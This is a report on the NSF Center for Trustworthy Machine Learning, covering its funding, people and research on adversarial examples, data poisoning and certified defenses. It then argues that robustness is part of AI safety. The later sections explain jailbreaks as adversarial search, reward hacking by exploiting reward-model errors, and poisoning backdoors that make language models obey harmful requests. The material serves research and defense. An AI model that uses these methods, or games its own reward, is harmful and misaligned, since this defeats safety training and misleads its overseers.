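# The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning: what it produced and what it means for AI safety

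## The center, its award and the problem it studied

The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning (CTML) was a joint project of six American universities on attacks against machine-learning systems and defenses against them. Patrick McDaniel, a computer-security researcher then at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State), led it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that pays for much of the basic research at US universities, announced the center on 24 October 2018. It funded the center with a Frontier award of $9,979,647 over five years, the largest kind of grant in its Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program.

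Machine-learning systems learn their behavior from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They can do very well on ordinary inputs and still fail badly on inputs chosen to make them fail. By 2018 researchers knew this best from image classifiers, programs that label pictures, and the same methods were coming into use in cars, finance and network monitoring.

### Adversarial examples

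An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that a neural network labeled correctly and had a computer search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label they had chosen. The altered photographs looked the same to a person, but in the paper's printed examples, the network labeled every one "ostrich".

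Random noise does far less damage than distortions chosen to fool a model. When Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits in noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, accuracy was still 51%. Chosen distortions about a sixteenth that size reduced it to zero. Some of the altered digits also fooled other models, with error rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models. This matters for security because an attacker without access to a system can build a substitute, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real system.

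The standard formula is the one in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let *x* be an input, *y* its correct label and θ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let *L* be the loss, which is large when the model's answer is badly wrong. The attacker may add any change δ that moves no single input value (no pixel, for an image) by more than a small limit ε. The loss under attack is then the largest loss over all the permitted changes:

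$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Averaged over the data, this quantity is a measure of adversarial robustness: how well a model keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. To attack the model is to look for the δ that achieves the maximum. To defend it is to look for parameters that make the average of that maximum small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

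In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model at each step and trains it on the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues used this method to train a network that correctly labeled more than 89% of handwritten digits under their strongest attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, the figure was 46%. Research on the problem had reached roughly this point a year before the center began.

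A linear model shows why small changes to an input can have a large effect on the output. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 input values by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.05 raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the score, so all 1,000 add 0.5. An input that scored −0.4, a "no", now scores 0.1, a "yes". If the attacker had chosen each direction by tossing a coin, most of the changes would have canceled out, and the score would typically have shifted by about 0.016.

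Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The shift grows with the number of inputs while the size of each change stays the same, and an ordinary photograph has far more than a thousand inputs. They thought neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient in place of the weights to find which way to move each input to raise the loss. It then moves every input that way in a single step of size ε. The attack made one digit-reading network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

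The attack works, but the explanation for it is in doubt for real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an input and its adversarial version lie in one region where the network behaves linearly, and found that they did not. The network passed from one linear region to another more often along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. The worked case is therefore exact for linear models and only suggestive for deep ones. Theorists are still working on the question, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

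### Threat models, poisoning and certified defenses

The formula assumes that the attacker can make any change up to ε and no others. This assumption is part of a threat model, the security term for a full statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that no experiment could refute the claims made for a defense without a threat model. The attacker might want to cause any error or one particular error. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious program to pass as harmless, not the reverse. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box" access, where the attacker has the whole model, to "black-box" access, where the attacker may only be able to send queries and read the answers.

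Carlini and colleagues concede that limiting an attacker to changes of at most ε per pixel is a poor match for real threats. A malware author, for example, can rewrite as much of a program as they like, provided it still does its damage. The researchers defend the limit as a well-defined exercise because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions, although passing the test proves little about such an attacker. Much of the later disagreement about the practical value of this research concerns the value of this exercise.

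They also give a reason to study the worst case even when no one intends harm. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but a determined search might find it.

An attack's success rate means little unless the threat model is stated, and rates cannot be compared across threat models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, contrasts an attack that makes a robot do worse at its task with one that plants a hidden command in advance. The success rates of these two attacks measure different risks.

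The hidden command is an example of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The model may misbehave generally, or it may have a backdoor, a flaw that makes it misbehave only when a certain trigger appears. Someone poisoning a model needs access to the data before training but no access afterward, while someone using an adversarial example needs access only to the finished system.

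Defenses against adversarial examples had a bad record when the center started. Researchers would publish a defense and test it against known attacks, then see it fail against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defense. Some defenses only scrambled the gradient, which stopped attacks that followed it but left adversarial examples that other search methods could find. Carlini and colleagues judged that most proposed defenses were quickly broken, and that tests with non-adaptive attacks were of very limited use.

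A certified defense is meant to escape this cycle by providing a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. In the linear case above, the proof is short. An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.05 can shift the score by at most 0.5, so an example that scores −0.6 is safe from every such attacker, including those using methods not yet invented.

For neural networks the proof is much harder, because the gradient differs from point to point. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang studied a small network with one hidden layer. They bounded how steep the score could get anywhere within the permitted changes. That bound was too hard to compute, so they replaced it with a looser one that a computer can solve efficiently, and trained the network to keep it low. Their method gives an upper bound on the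 worst case, whereas an attack gives only a lower bound because a better attack may exist. On handwritten digits, they could guarantee that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) would push the error above 35%. This guarantee was weak, since the network's error on unaltered digits was 4.2%, and it covered a very easy task. Later that year, in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, the same researchers obtained useful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained with their method in mind.

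Percy Liang was a founding member of the center, and Jacob Steinhardt joined later. But the first of these papers came out in January 2018, nine months before the award began, so it is not one of the center's results.

### What the award was for

Gary Price, who runs a news site for librarians, posted the foundation's announcement on the day it came out, as Price (2018), *National Science Foundation (NSF) Awards $78.2 Million*. The total in that title covered more than 225 new projects, and the center took about an eighth of it. The abstract of the award, which Penn State's *SaTC* project page carries in full, sets out three directions of research:

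- **Attacks on trained models.** The center would develop formal measurements of robustness against adversarial examples and study the limits and costs of attacks.
- **Attacks on training data.** It would look for measures of robustness to poisoning, and for training methods that hold up when someone has tampered with the data.
- **Abuse and theft.** It would study the misuse of generative models, which produce text, images or other content, to make fakes. It would also look for ways to stop someone from copying a model by querying it and learning from the answers.

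All three directions involve an attacker. The abstract does not mention misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, with or without an attacker. When Penn State announced the grant, McDaniel hoped for "a new science of safe machine learning", but explained the phrase in security terms, as preventing anyone from exploiting the technology to hurt the people who use it. The founding documents do not establish whether work on that aim also helps with AI safety in the wider sense.

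Seven researchers led the work at the six universities: McDaniel at Penn State, Dan Boneh and Percy Liang at Stanford, Kamalika Chaudhuri at the University of California, San Diego, David Evans at the University of Virginia, Somesh Jha at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley. Their backgrounds were in cryptography, statistics and machine learning as well as security. Chaudhuri, for example, had just studied classifiers that label an input based on the most similar training examples. According to UC San Diego's *$10M grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2018), that work showed that more training data would make such classifiers more robust.

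The roster changed at least once. *The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (McDaniel, Hasan and colleagues, 2022), a poster for a June 2022 meeting of NSF grant holders, lists Steinhardt instead of Song for Berkeley and gives no reason for the change. Nearly four years into the project, the poster still listed adaptive attackers who get around defenses and a lack of strong provable guarantees among the open challenges.

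The center also promised in the abstract to produce a massive open online course on trustworthy machine learning, hold an annual conference, run a joint summer school aimed at underrepresented groups, and give webinars for high-school students through She++, an organization that introduces girls to computer science. On the center's *Outreach & Education* page, the members explained that robustness could still be dealt with before machine learning was widely used in critical systems, and that they wanted to build a research community that would outlast the grant. By 2022, their list of outreach work included a new conference planned for 2023, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning.

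### The move to Wisconsin and the money

In August 2022 McDaniel left Penn State for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which was already a member of the center through Jha, but he remained the center's director. Research assistants moved with him, including Ryan Sheatsley, who spent the last year of his doctorate in Madison. Sheatsley said in UW–Madison's *Professor Patrick McDaniel Takes CDIS to New Heights* that he could not imagine doing graduate school with another advisor.

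The project followed under a new award, number 2343611, for $3,366,846. The new award has the same title and abstract as the old one and a start date of 1 October 2022. HigherGov's *Satc* record, part of a commercial database of federal grants, shows that the end date has moved from 30 September 2024 to 30 September 2026. The Penn State award closed in 2023, and according to CPS-VO's *SaTC* entry, the University of Virginia award did too. The project, originally five years long, therefore had eight years at its lead institution, long enough to reach the period when McDaniel's group began working on language models.

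It is hard to say what each part of the center cost. Each university in a collaborative project like this can hold its own award, and the published figures differ even for the same award. Grantome, another grants database, lists an early figure for Penn State's award, number 1805310, that is about $2 million lower than the university's own. McDaniel's curriculum vitae gives a third figure for Penn State's share and a different total for the whole center.

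| Record | What it covers | Amount | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State, announcement | Whole center | $9.98 million | Five years |
| McDaniel, curriculum vitae | Whole center | $9,649,366 | 15 Aug 2018 – 31 Mar 2023 |
| McDaniel, curriculum vitae | Penn State's share | $2,044,550 | Same |
| Grantome | Penn State award | $2,954,421 | 1 Oct 2018 – 30 Sep 2023 |
| Penn State, project page | Penn State award | $4,971,520 | 1 Oct 2018 – 31 Oct 2023 |
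| HigherGov | Madison award | $3,366,846 | 1 Oct 2022 – 30 Sep 2026 |

Adding these amounts together could count some money twice, because the Madison award may well include funds that the foundation had first promised to Penn State. The announced total of just under $10 million is the safest figure for the center as a whole.

The end date is slightly uncertain because HigherGov last changed its record on 4 April 2025, so any later extension would be missing from it. No project outcomes report, the short public account of results that NSF publishes for finished grants, had turned up for the center by early December 2026. One may still appear, since the Madison award was due to end only in September 2026.

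## Papers, trained researchers and institutions

Without an outcomes report, the closest thing to an official tally of the center's work is one line on a June 2022 slide, where McDaniel and colleagues counted more than 50 publications and 65 keynotes and distinguished lectures. The slide doesn't list the individual publications or talks, and the center still had four years to run. The number of talks is especially hard to interpret because it can include many that have little to do with the award. McDaniel lists three keynotes for 2022, two on sustainability and one on the security of internet-connected devices.

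Papers are easier to check because researchers deposit them in NSF's public repository under the numbers of the grants that supported them. It is reasonable to credit the center with any paper that acknowledges one of its awards, and by that rule the repository holds about 40 different papers. The real total is almost certainly higher, because this count leaves out Penn State's original award and all but one of Berkeley's papers.

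About half of the 40 abstracts are on adversarial examples, and only two are on data poisoning, although it was one of the award's three directions. Some of the others have little to do with attacks on models. For example, NSF's list for the Madison award includes a large study of people writing code with and without an AI assistant based on an early OpenAI coding model. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

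An acknowledgment shows that the award supported a paper, but the paper might have been written without it. The Madison list also includes a paper on tuning the rules that conventional intrusion detectors use to spot known attacks, which a security group might well have written without a center for machine learning. *Natural Adversarial Examples* is listed under the Berkeley award. But its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, credits two fellowships with supporting his research, one from a different NSF program and one from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

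### Impossible attacks and untried ones

The attacks described so far can change each input value separately. This works for photographs, since any combination of pixel values is still a picture, but the fields in a record of network traffic depend on one another. A connection that sent no packets cannot have sent 500 bytes. An attack that adjusts each field separately can easily produce an impossible record like this, and a real intruder gains nothing if a model misclassifies it.

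*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) measured how often adversarial examples break the rules of their domain. A 2022 poster by McDaniel and colleagues reported that up to 80% of the examples from leading attacks did so, and that making these examples obey the rules restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy.

The finding somewhat supports critics who call the field's tests unrealistic. It is only modestly encouraging for defenders, because an attacker who knows the rules can search for examples that obey them. The evidence linking this paper to the center is the poster, which presents it as one of the center's main results.

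*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2023), by Sheatsley, Hoak, Pauley and McDaniel, is about attacks that researchers had overlooked. People were testing models against a handful of known attacks, each with its own assumptions. The paper splits an attack into a "surface", roughly what the attack tries to increase or decrease, and a "traveler", how it changes the input to do so. Combining the options for each part gave 576 attacks, 568 of them new, so testing a model against all eight known ones covered only about 1.4% of the total.

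To compare the 576 attacks, the researchers defined a theoretical baseline, the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which does at least as well as any attack in the collection, and scored each attack by how far it fell short. They ran the comparison on seven datasets, with robust and ordinary models, under three threat models that counted the computation required as well as the size of the change to the input. According to the abstract in NSF's repository, an attack's success depended heavily on the domain, the model and the threat model. A defense that holds up in one setting may therefore fail in another, even against the same attacks. Because the baseline covers only these 576 attacks, a model that withstands them all still lacks the guarantee of a certified defense.

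### How far apart the classes lie

Chaudhuri's group at San Diego asked how many more training examples a model needs to be robust as well as accurate. Most earlier theory dealt with classes that overlap or nearly touch. The San Diego result is about data in which a clear gap separates the classes, so that some linear model gets every example right even under attack. Let *n* be the number of training examples and *d* the number of values in each input. Ordinary error is the chance of mislabeling a new input, and robust error is the chance that some permitted change would make the model mislabel it. With *C* and *c* as constants, the abstract in NSF's repository gives these bounds:

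$$\text{ordinary error} \le \frac{C}{n}, \qquad \text{robust error} \ge \frac{c\,d}{n}$$

The first bound holds for the method that places the boundary as far as possible from both classes. The second holds for every method, on a large family of such datasets. With 1,000 input values and both constants set to 1 for simplicity, 100 examples are enough to bring ordinary error down to 1%, but reaching 1% robust error takes at least 100,000.

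Intuitively, an accurate boundary can fall almost anywhere in the gap. But if the attacker can move an input nearly all the way across its side of the gap, a robust boundary has to be in almost exactly one place, and finding that place means estimating a direction in 1,000 dimensions. When the permitted change is much smaller than the gap, robustness no longer requires extra training data, and the group gave an algorithm whose robust error also shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

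This theorem covers only linear models. For neural networks, there is experimental evidence that more data helps, even without labels. In a Stanford paper from NSF's repository, researchers added 500,000 unlabeled pictures to CIFAR-10, had a model label them, and then trained a robust model on the enlarged set. It beat the best previous robust accuracy by more than five percentage points. On photographs of house numbers, the gain was 4 to 10 points, within a point of what the true labels would have given. Attackers outside the laboratory can use more than one kind of change to an input, but another Stanford paper found that models trained against several kinds at once were less robust to each kind than models trained against that kind alone.

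The gap between classes also matters for data poisoning. Evans's group at Virginia studied an attacker who slips a few crafted examples into the training data to make a linear model less accurate overall. The best known attacks greatly reduced accuracy on some standard datasets but had very little effect on others, even when the model had no defense.

In a 2023 paper, the group explained much of that difference. They assumed that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster and worked out the most damaging attack possible. According to the abstract in NSF's repository, even this attack does little harm if the clusters are compact and far apart, and if the attacker can place poisoned examples only within a small region. Developers can partly control the last condition by rejecting implausible training examples, which limits how far each poisoned example can shift the boundary between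 classes.

An earlier Virginia paper presented an attack that adds poisoned examples to the training data to steer the model toward a particular corrupted model chosen by the attacker. The distance between the trained model and this target shrinks with the square root of the number of poisoned examples, so halving the distance takes four times as many. The group also proved a minimum number of examples that any attacker would need to reach a given target. These proofs cover linear models and others whose training problem is convex, meaning that it has no false low points where the search could get stuck. The training problem for deep networks is not convex, so the proofs do not apply to them.

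### Where the researchers went

Five of McDaniel's doctoral students graduated while the center was running, and four of them now hold faculty posts. The graduation dates and posts below come from McDaniel's website for his students and from the page *Graduated PhD Students* for four students from Evans's group.

| Researcher | Adviser and year | Main subject | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z. Berkay Celik | McDaniel, 2019 | Internet-connected devices | Associate professor, Purdue |
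| Ryan Sheatsley | McDaniel, 2024 | Adversarial examples | Postdoctoral researcher, UW–Madison |
| Eric Pauley | McDaniel, 2025 | Cloud and internet security | Assistant professor, Virginia Tech; head of DScope Security |
| Quinn Burke | McDaniel, 2026 | Cloud storage and networks | Assistant professor, Arizona |
| Blaine Hoak | McDaniel, 2026 | Robustness of image classifiers | Assistant professor, UT Dallas |
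| Xiao Zhang | Evans, 2022 | Limits of robustness | Faculty, CISPA Helmholtz Center, Germany |
| Bargav Jayaraman | Evans, 2022 | Privacy attacks on models | Meta |
| Fnu Suya | Evans, 2023 | Limits of data poisoning | Assistant professor, Tennessee |
| Anshuman Suri | Evans, 2024 | Privacy of training data | Postdoctoral researcher, Northeastern |

The center does not deserve credit for all nine careers. Celik graduated within about a year of its start, and most of Celik's papers from those years on McDaniel's publication list are about smart-home devices. Burke's are mostly about networks and storage. Sheatsley and Hoak have the strongest claim to be products of the center. Pauley worked mainly on cloud security but also helped write both of the papers on attacks described above.

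The dissertations at Virginia match the papers more closely. Suya's, *On the Limits of Data Poisoning Attacks*, is on the same subject as the poisoning papers, and Suri's is on the privacy questions that several papers under the Madison award address. Zhang's is on intrinsic robustness, the best robustness any model could achieve on a given task.

Intrinsic robustness matters because some theorists had argued that adversarial examples are unavoidable. In spaces with very many dimensions, a set containing even a modest share of the inputs can lie close to nearly all the others. If a model gets the inputs in such a set wrong, a small change to almost any input can lead to an error. The Virginia group developed a way to estimate how strong this effect is in real image datasets. According to the abstract in NSF's repository, it was too weak to explain why the best classifiers of the time were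 so vulnerable. Those classifiers were failing for some other reason, and this argument gives no reason to think that better ones are impossible.

Nicolas Papernot, now an associate professor at Toronto, is probably the best-known researcher associated with the center. The center's outreach page features Papernot as a recent graduate doing advanced research on machine-learning security, but Papernot finished a doctorate with McDaniel in spring 2018, before the award began.

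The same caution applies to a Test of Time award that McDaniel lists for 2026. The IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy gave it to *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published in 2016. The award is good evidence that the foundation chose an influential team, but the team did that work before the center existed.

### A conference, a journal and advice to government

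The clearest institutional result is the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Penn State's *NSF Student Travel Grant for 2023 IEEE Conference* describes it as the first stand-alone conference on the vulnerabilities of machine learning. Until then, researchers in the field had mostly published at general security or machine-learning conferences. The center listed the conference among its contributions to education. McDaniel held the travel grant, which was separate from the center's award and was meant to send 15 U.S.-based graduate students to the first meeting. The conference was still meeting in April 2025, after the center's Penn State and Virginia awards had closed. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel had a paper at that meeting, in Copenhagen.

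McDaniel also founded a journal, *ACM Transactions on AI Security and Privacy*, and is its editor-in-chief. A specialist journal and conference can matter a good deal to a young field, because its researchers can publish there without first persuading reviewers from other fields that the subject belongs. The center's contribution to either is harder to judge. McDaniel was already a senior figure who had edited another journal from the same publisher, and he might have started this one without the center.

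The center's leaders also advised the US government on which research to fund. McDaniel and John Launchbury wrote a 2020 report on AI and cybersecurity for subcommittees of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. In *Biography*, McDaniel describes the report as a plan for national priorities in government spending on the security of AI. In 2023 McDaniel and Farinaz Koushanfar wrote a vision statement for the next decade of the NSF program that had funded the center.

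A joint report for the NSF and its German counterpart, the DFG, came between these. It grew out of an invitation-only workshop in January 2021 and a larger online meeting that May. Four of the center's lead researchers (McDaniel, Chaudhuri, Jha and Evans) contributed, and three years into the center's work they still regarded the main problems as unsolved. In *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document*, McDaniel, Holz and colleagues (2021) wrote that systems had weak defenses, "in almost every known instance breakable", and that the best methods of formal verification could handle only small models, while several companies already had models with billions of parameters. They also saw little commercial incentive to pay for robust models, and reported that experts could not agree on which threat models were realistic.

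These reports show that funding agencies wanted the center's advice, but not whether that advice changed what the agencies funded.

### Outreach promised and delivered

The award abstract promised an annual conference, an online course, a summer school and high-school webinars. The conference began in 2023, the last year of the original five-year plan. The record of the other three is less complete. The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning links to a YouTube webinar on adversarial machine learning and to ordinary university courses at Virginia and Berkeley, but lists no open online course. It describes the summer school as a plan that would use the format of an earlier school on software verification. The closest thing to a summer school that it lists is a short course at an existing international school on security.

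The center did more for younger students than the abstract had promised. By June 2022, according to McDaniel and colleagues, its members had run a week of training for middle- and high-school teachers, taken part in Girls Who Code in 2021 and 2022, worked in San Francisco with AI4ALL, a program for underrepresented high-school students, and held summer camps at all the universities. At least 14 undergraduates, about half of them women, had done research with the center, eight of them at Virginia. *Graduated PhD Students* also lists undergraduates, including one who worked on poisoning attacks and another on black-box attacks. These two went on to doctoral study at Northeastern and Cornell.

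The poster gives no attendance figures for the camps or the teacher training, so their reach is unknown. Since 2023, much of the visible public outreach has been McDaniel's talks on AI, including some at public libraries, a technical college and a meeting of retired union members in Madison.

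## The case that adversarial robustness is part of AI safety

The award abstract does not mention misalignment, but some of the center's money went to people who were working on it. Several of them reasonably count adversarial robustness as part of AI safety. The overlap in people and funding is easy to document but is a weak argument for that view. A stronger argument is that some AI safety problems have the same mathematical form as the attacks the center studied, including one problem that involves no attacker.

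### Shared people and money

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that tests whether language models can predict common moral judgments. The paper is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. According to its acknowledgments, the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid for the dataset, and Open Philanthropy supported Hendrycks through a fellowship. NSF Frontier Award 1804794 also supported the research.

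That is almost certainly the center's Berkeley award. Song and Steinhardt are both co-authors, and both advised Hendrycks at Berkeley and led the center's work there at different times. NSF lists another paper by the same three researchers, *Natural Adversarial Examples*, under the Berkeley award.

The same award number appears in Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model of the time, answered 43.9% of the questions correctly, against an estimated 89.8% for human experts. MMLU measures what a model knows, so it is at most indirectly a safety result, although Hendrycks and colleagues argued that models would need to do well on its law and morality questions to be aligned with human values. Neither paper is mainly about attacks. The grant was for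 security research but supported students with wider interests, which is common in universities.

Funders worried about advanced AI have also paid for work on robustness. Open Philanthropy reimbursed Steinhardt and three others $2,351 for the technology costs of studying robustness to unforeseen adversaries. The sum is small, but Open Philanthropy filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. Song takes part in a program called Science of Trustworthy AI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Dawn Song*. These labels are evidence of what the funders believed, but the funders could have been wrong.

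### Robustness on a list of safety problems

Hendrycks and Steinhardt set out their own view in a research agenda with Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided the subject into four problems:

- **Robustness:** building models that withstand attackers and rare events.
- **Monitoring:** detecting malicious use, misleading outputs and hidden functions such as backdoors.
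- **Alignment:** building models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely.
- **External safety:** using machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle these systems, such as cyberattacks.

Much of their case for robustness concerns accidents. A self-driving car has to recognize a stop sign that is tilted or partly hidden, and ignore a picture of one on somebody's shirt. They suggested that a system built to withstand the worst an attacker can do may also better handle difficult situations that arise by chance.

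The center's work fits this scheme fairly well. Attacks on trained models come under robustness, and backdoors and the misuse of models come under monitoring. Nothing in the award abstract corresponds to alignment. The scheme makes the center's subject part of AI safety largely because Hendrycks and colleagues define safety research broadly enough to cover almost any long-term or rare risk from machine learning. Someone could accept that definition and still think that work on robustness does nothing for alignment.

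They also warned researchers against focusing too much on tiny changes to inputs. Someone trying to get a picture past a copyright filter, for example, can rotate it instead.

### Why a jailbreak has the form of an adversarial example

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, for instance by telling ChatGPT they were researchers who needed examples of what a chatbot should not say. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) treated finding jailbreaks as a search for adversarial examples.

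Someone attacking an image classifier searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. For someone attacking a chatbot, the permitted inputs are the messages a user can send, and the aim is a harmful response. Let *X* be the user's message, and let *A* and *B* be the text before and after it, which the user cannot alter. Gen is the model's response to the whole text, and *H* is 1 if that response is harmful and 0 if it is not. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker wants to solve

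$$\max_{X}\; \Pr\big[\,H(\mathrm{Gen}(A, X, B)) = 1\,\big]$$

This is the inner part of the robustness formula, with harm in place of the loss and possible messages in place of small changes to an image. The message does not have to resemble an innocent one, because a user who wants a harmful answer does not need to hide the attack from anyone. But searching over messages is harder than searching over image changes. An attack on an image can follow the gradient because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, whereas text is made of separate pieces called tokens.

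Carlini and colleagues first tried two existing text attacks on Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training, and neither succeeded more than about 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they made test problems on an older model, GPT-2, for which a brute-force search had already found an input that worked. The better attack solved only 11% of these problems, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its low success rate on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that the chatbot was robust. Researchers had earlier overestimated the robustness of image classifiers because they tested defenses against weak attacks.

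The team then attacked chatbots that accept pictures as well as text, using the method that Mądry and colleagues had applied to image classifiers. The attacks succeeded every time on all four versions the team tested. The team conjectured that better text attacks would also work.

Later experience fits that conjecture. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests models for companies and governments, has found universal jailbreaks in models from all the leading developers, according to *Adam Gleave*, an AI Frontiers profile of FAR.AI's chief executive. If AI safety includes stopping people from misusing capable models, these jailbreaks are a strong reason to count adversarial robustness as part of it.

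### Training as a search for errors

A second argument applies even when no user is malicious. Developers usually can't write down what makes an answer good, so they train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI argued that this training gives the main model an incentive to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

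Write the score of an answer *a* as its true value plus an error:

$$R(a) = V(a) + e(a)$$

Training favors answers with a high *R*, which an answer can get either because it is good or because the reward model greatly overrates it. Suppose there are 10,000 possible answers with true values from 0 to 10, and the reward model scores all of them correctly except one worthless answer, which it scores at 20 instead of 0. The average error is only 0.002, and someone who checks 100 answers at random has a 99% chance of missing the mistake. But a thorough search for the highest score will always end at the worthless answer.

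Errors can be too rare to affect average accuracy and still be easy to find by searching. Attackers rely on this to find adversarial examples. The search does not have to be malicious or sophisticated, since an ordinary training algorithm can find errors in the system that scores a model's outputs. The result is reward hacking, where the model gets high scores without doing what its developers wanted.

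The ETHICS paper contains a good example, although the paper had a different purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model to score how pleasant events are. On the ordinary test, it ranked pairs of events correctly 79.5% of the time. Yet it scored winning $100,000 slightly higher than winning $101,000, and everyone on Earth dying higher than being in a severe car accident. An agent trained to maximize that score would prefer the worse outcome in both cases.

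Researchers have found the problem in more recent systems too. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) that current reward models often give high scores to poor answers unlike those they were trained on. They searched automatically for such answers and used them in adversarial training, the same basic defense that Mądry and colleagues used for images.

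FAR.AI extended the argument to other alignment methods, many of which use one AI system to help train or check another. Its ratings, which it calls subjective, depend partly on whether the main system gains anything by fooling the helper:

| Method | Incentive to exploit the helper | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI helps people judge work they cannot easily check | High | High |
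| Imitating demonstrations | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing a model with separate tools | Medium | Low to medium |

FAR.AI's work on the board game Go is evidence that these errors will not disappear as AI systems become more capable. Its researchers trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train the Go program KataGo, and the adversary beat a superhuman version of KataGo 97% of the time. They had chosen Go because they expected such programs, which are built to beat opponents, to be unusually hard to exploit. They acknowledged that the result might not carry over to other kinds of AI.

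The reward-error argument has limits, some of which FAR.AI stated itself. If people keep rating the main model's answers during training, they can notice when it has found a mistake in the reward model and correct it. This helps unless the main model finds new mistakes faster than people can correct them or learns to fool the people too. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens.

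There may also be better solutions than robust reward models. FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about alignment methods that still work when some of their parts are vulnerable. It noted that robustness had already received a lot of attention for only modest progress, and it estimated a 20% chance that anyone would solve the problem before AI transformed society. So the argument gives safety researchers a reason to care about robustness, but a weaker reason to fund more research like the center's.

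### Poisoned language models

Language models train on huge amounts of text from the public web, where an attacker can post whatever they like. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text for an attacker to supply.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on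 more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of those tokens would take about 155,000 documents of the average length used in the attack. The attack needed 250, or 0.00016% of the tokens.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. There, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused, so the poisoning undid safety training.

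These experiments leave many questions open. Writing gibberish is harmless, and Souly and colleagues chose it because it was easy to measure. When they planted another backdoor, which made a model switch to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened it. And 13 billion parameters is small compared with GPT-3, which had 175 billion in 2020.

Clean data can also have the opposite effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that poisoned examples with little or no effect alone can create a backdoor once a developer mixes in clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, the planted behavior was answering in German, and a model trained only on the poisoned examples never did so. The effect was strongest with a mixture and almost absent when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

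They suggest that a model trained only on poisoned data connects the behavior with the task. A model that also sees clean examples of the task, without the trigger or the behavior, learns to connect the behavior with the trigger instead. If that is right, a developer who tests suspicious data by training a model on that data alone could miss the danger.

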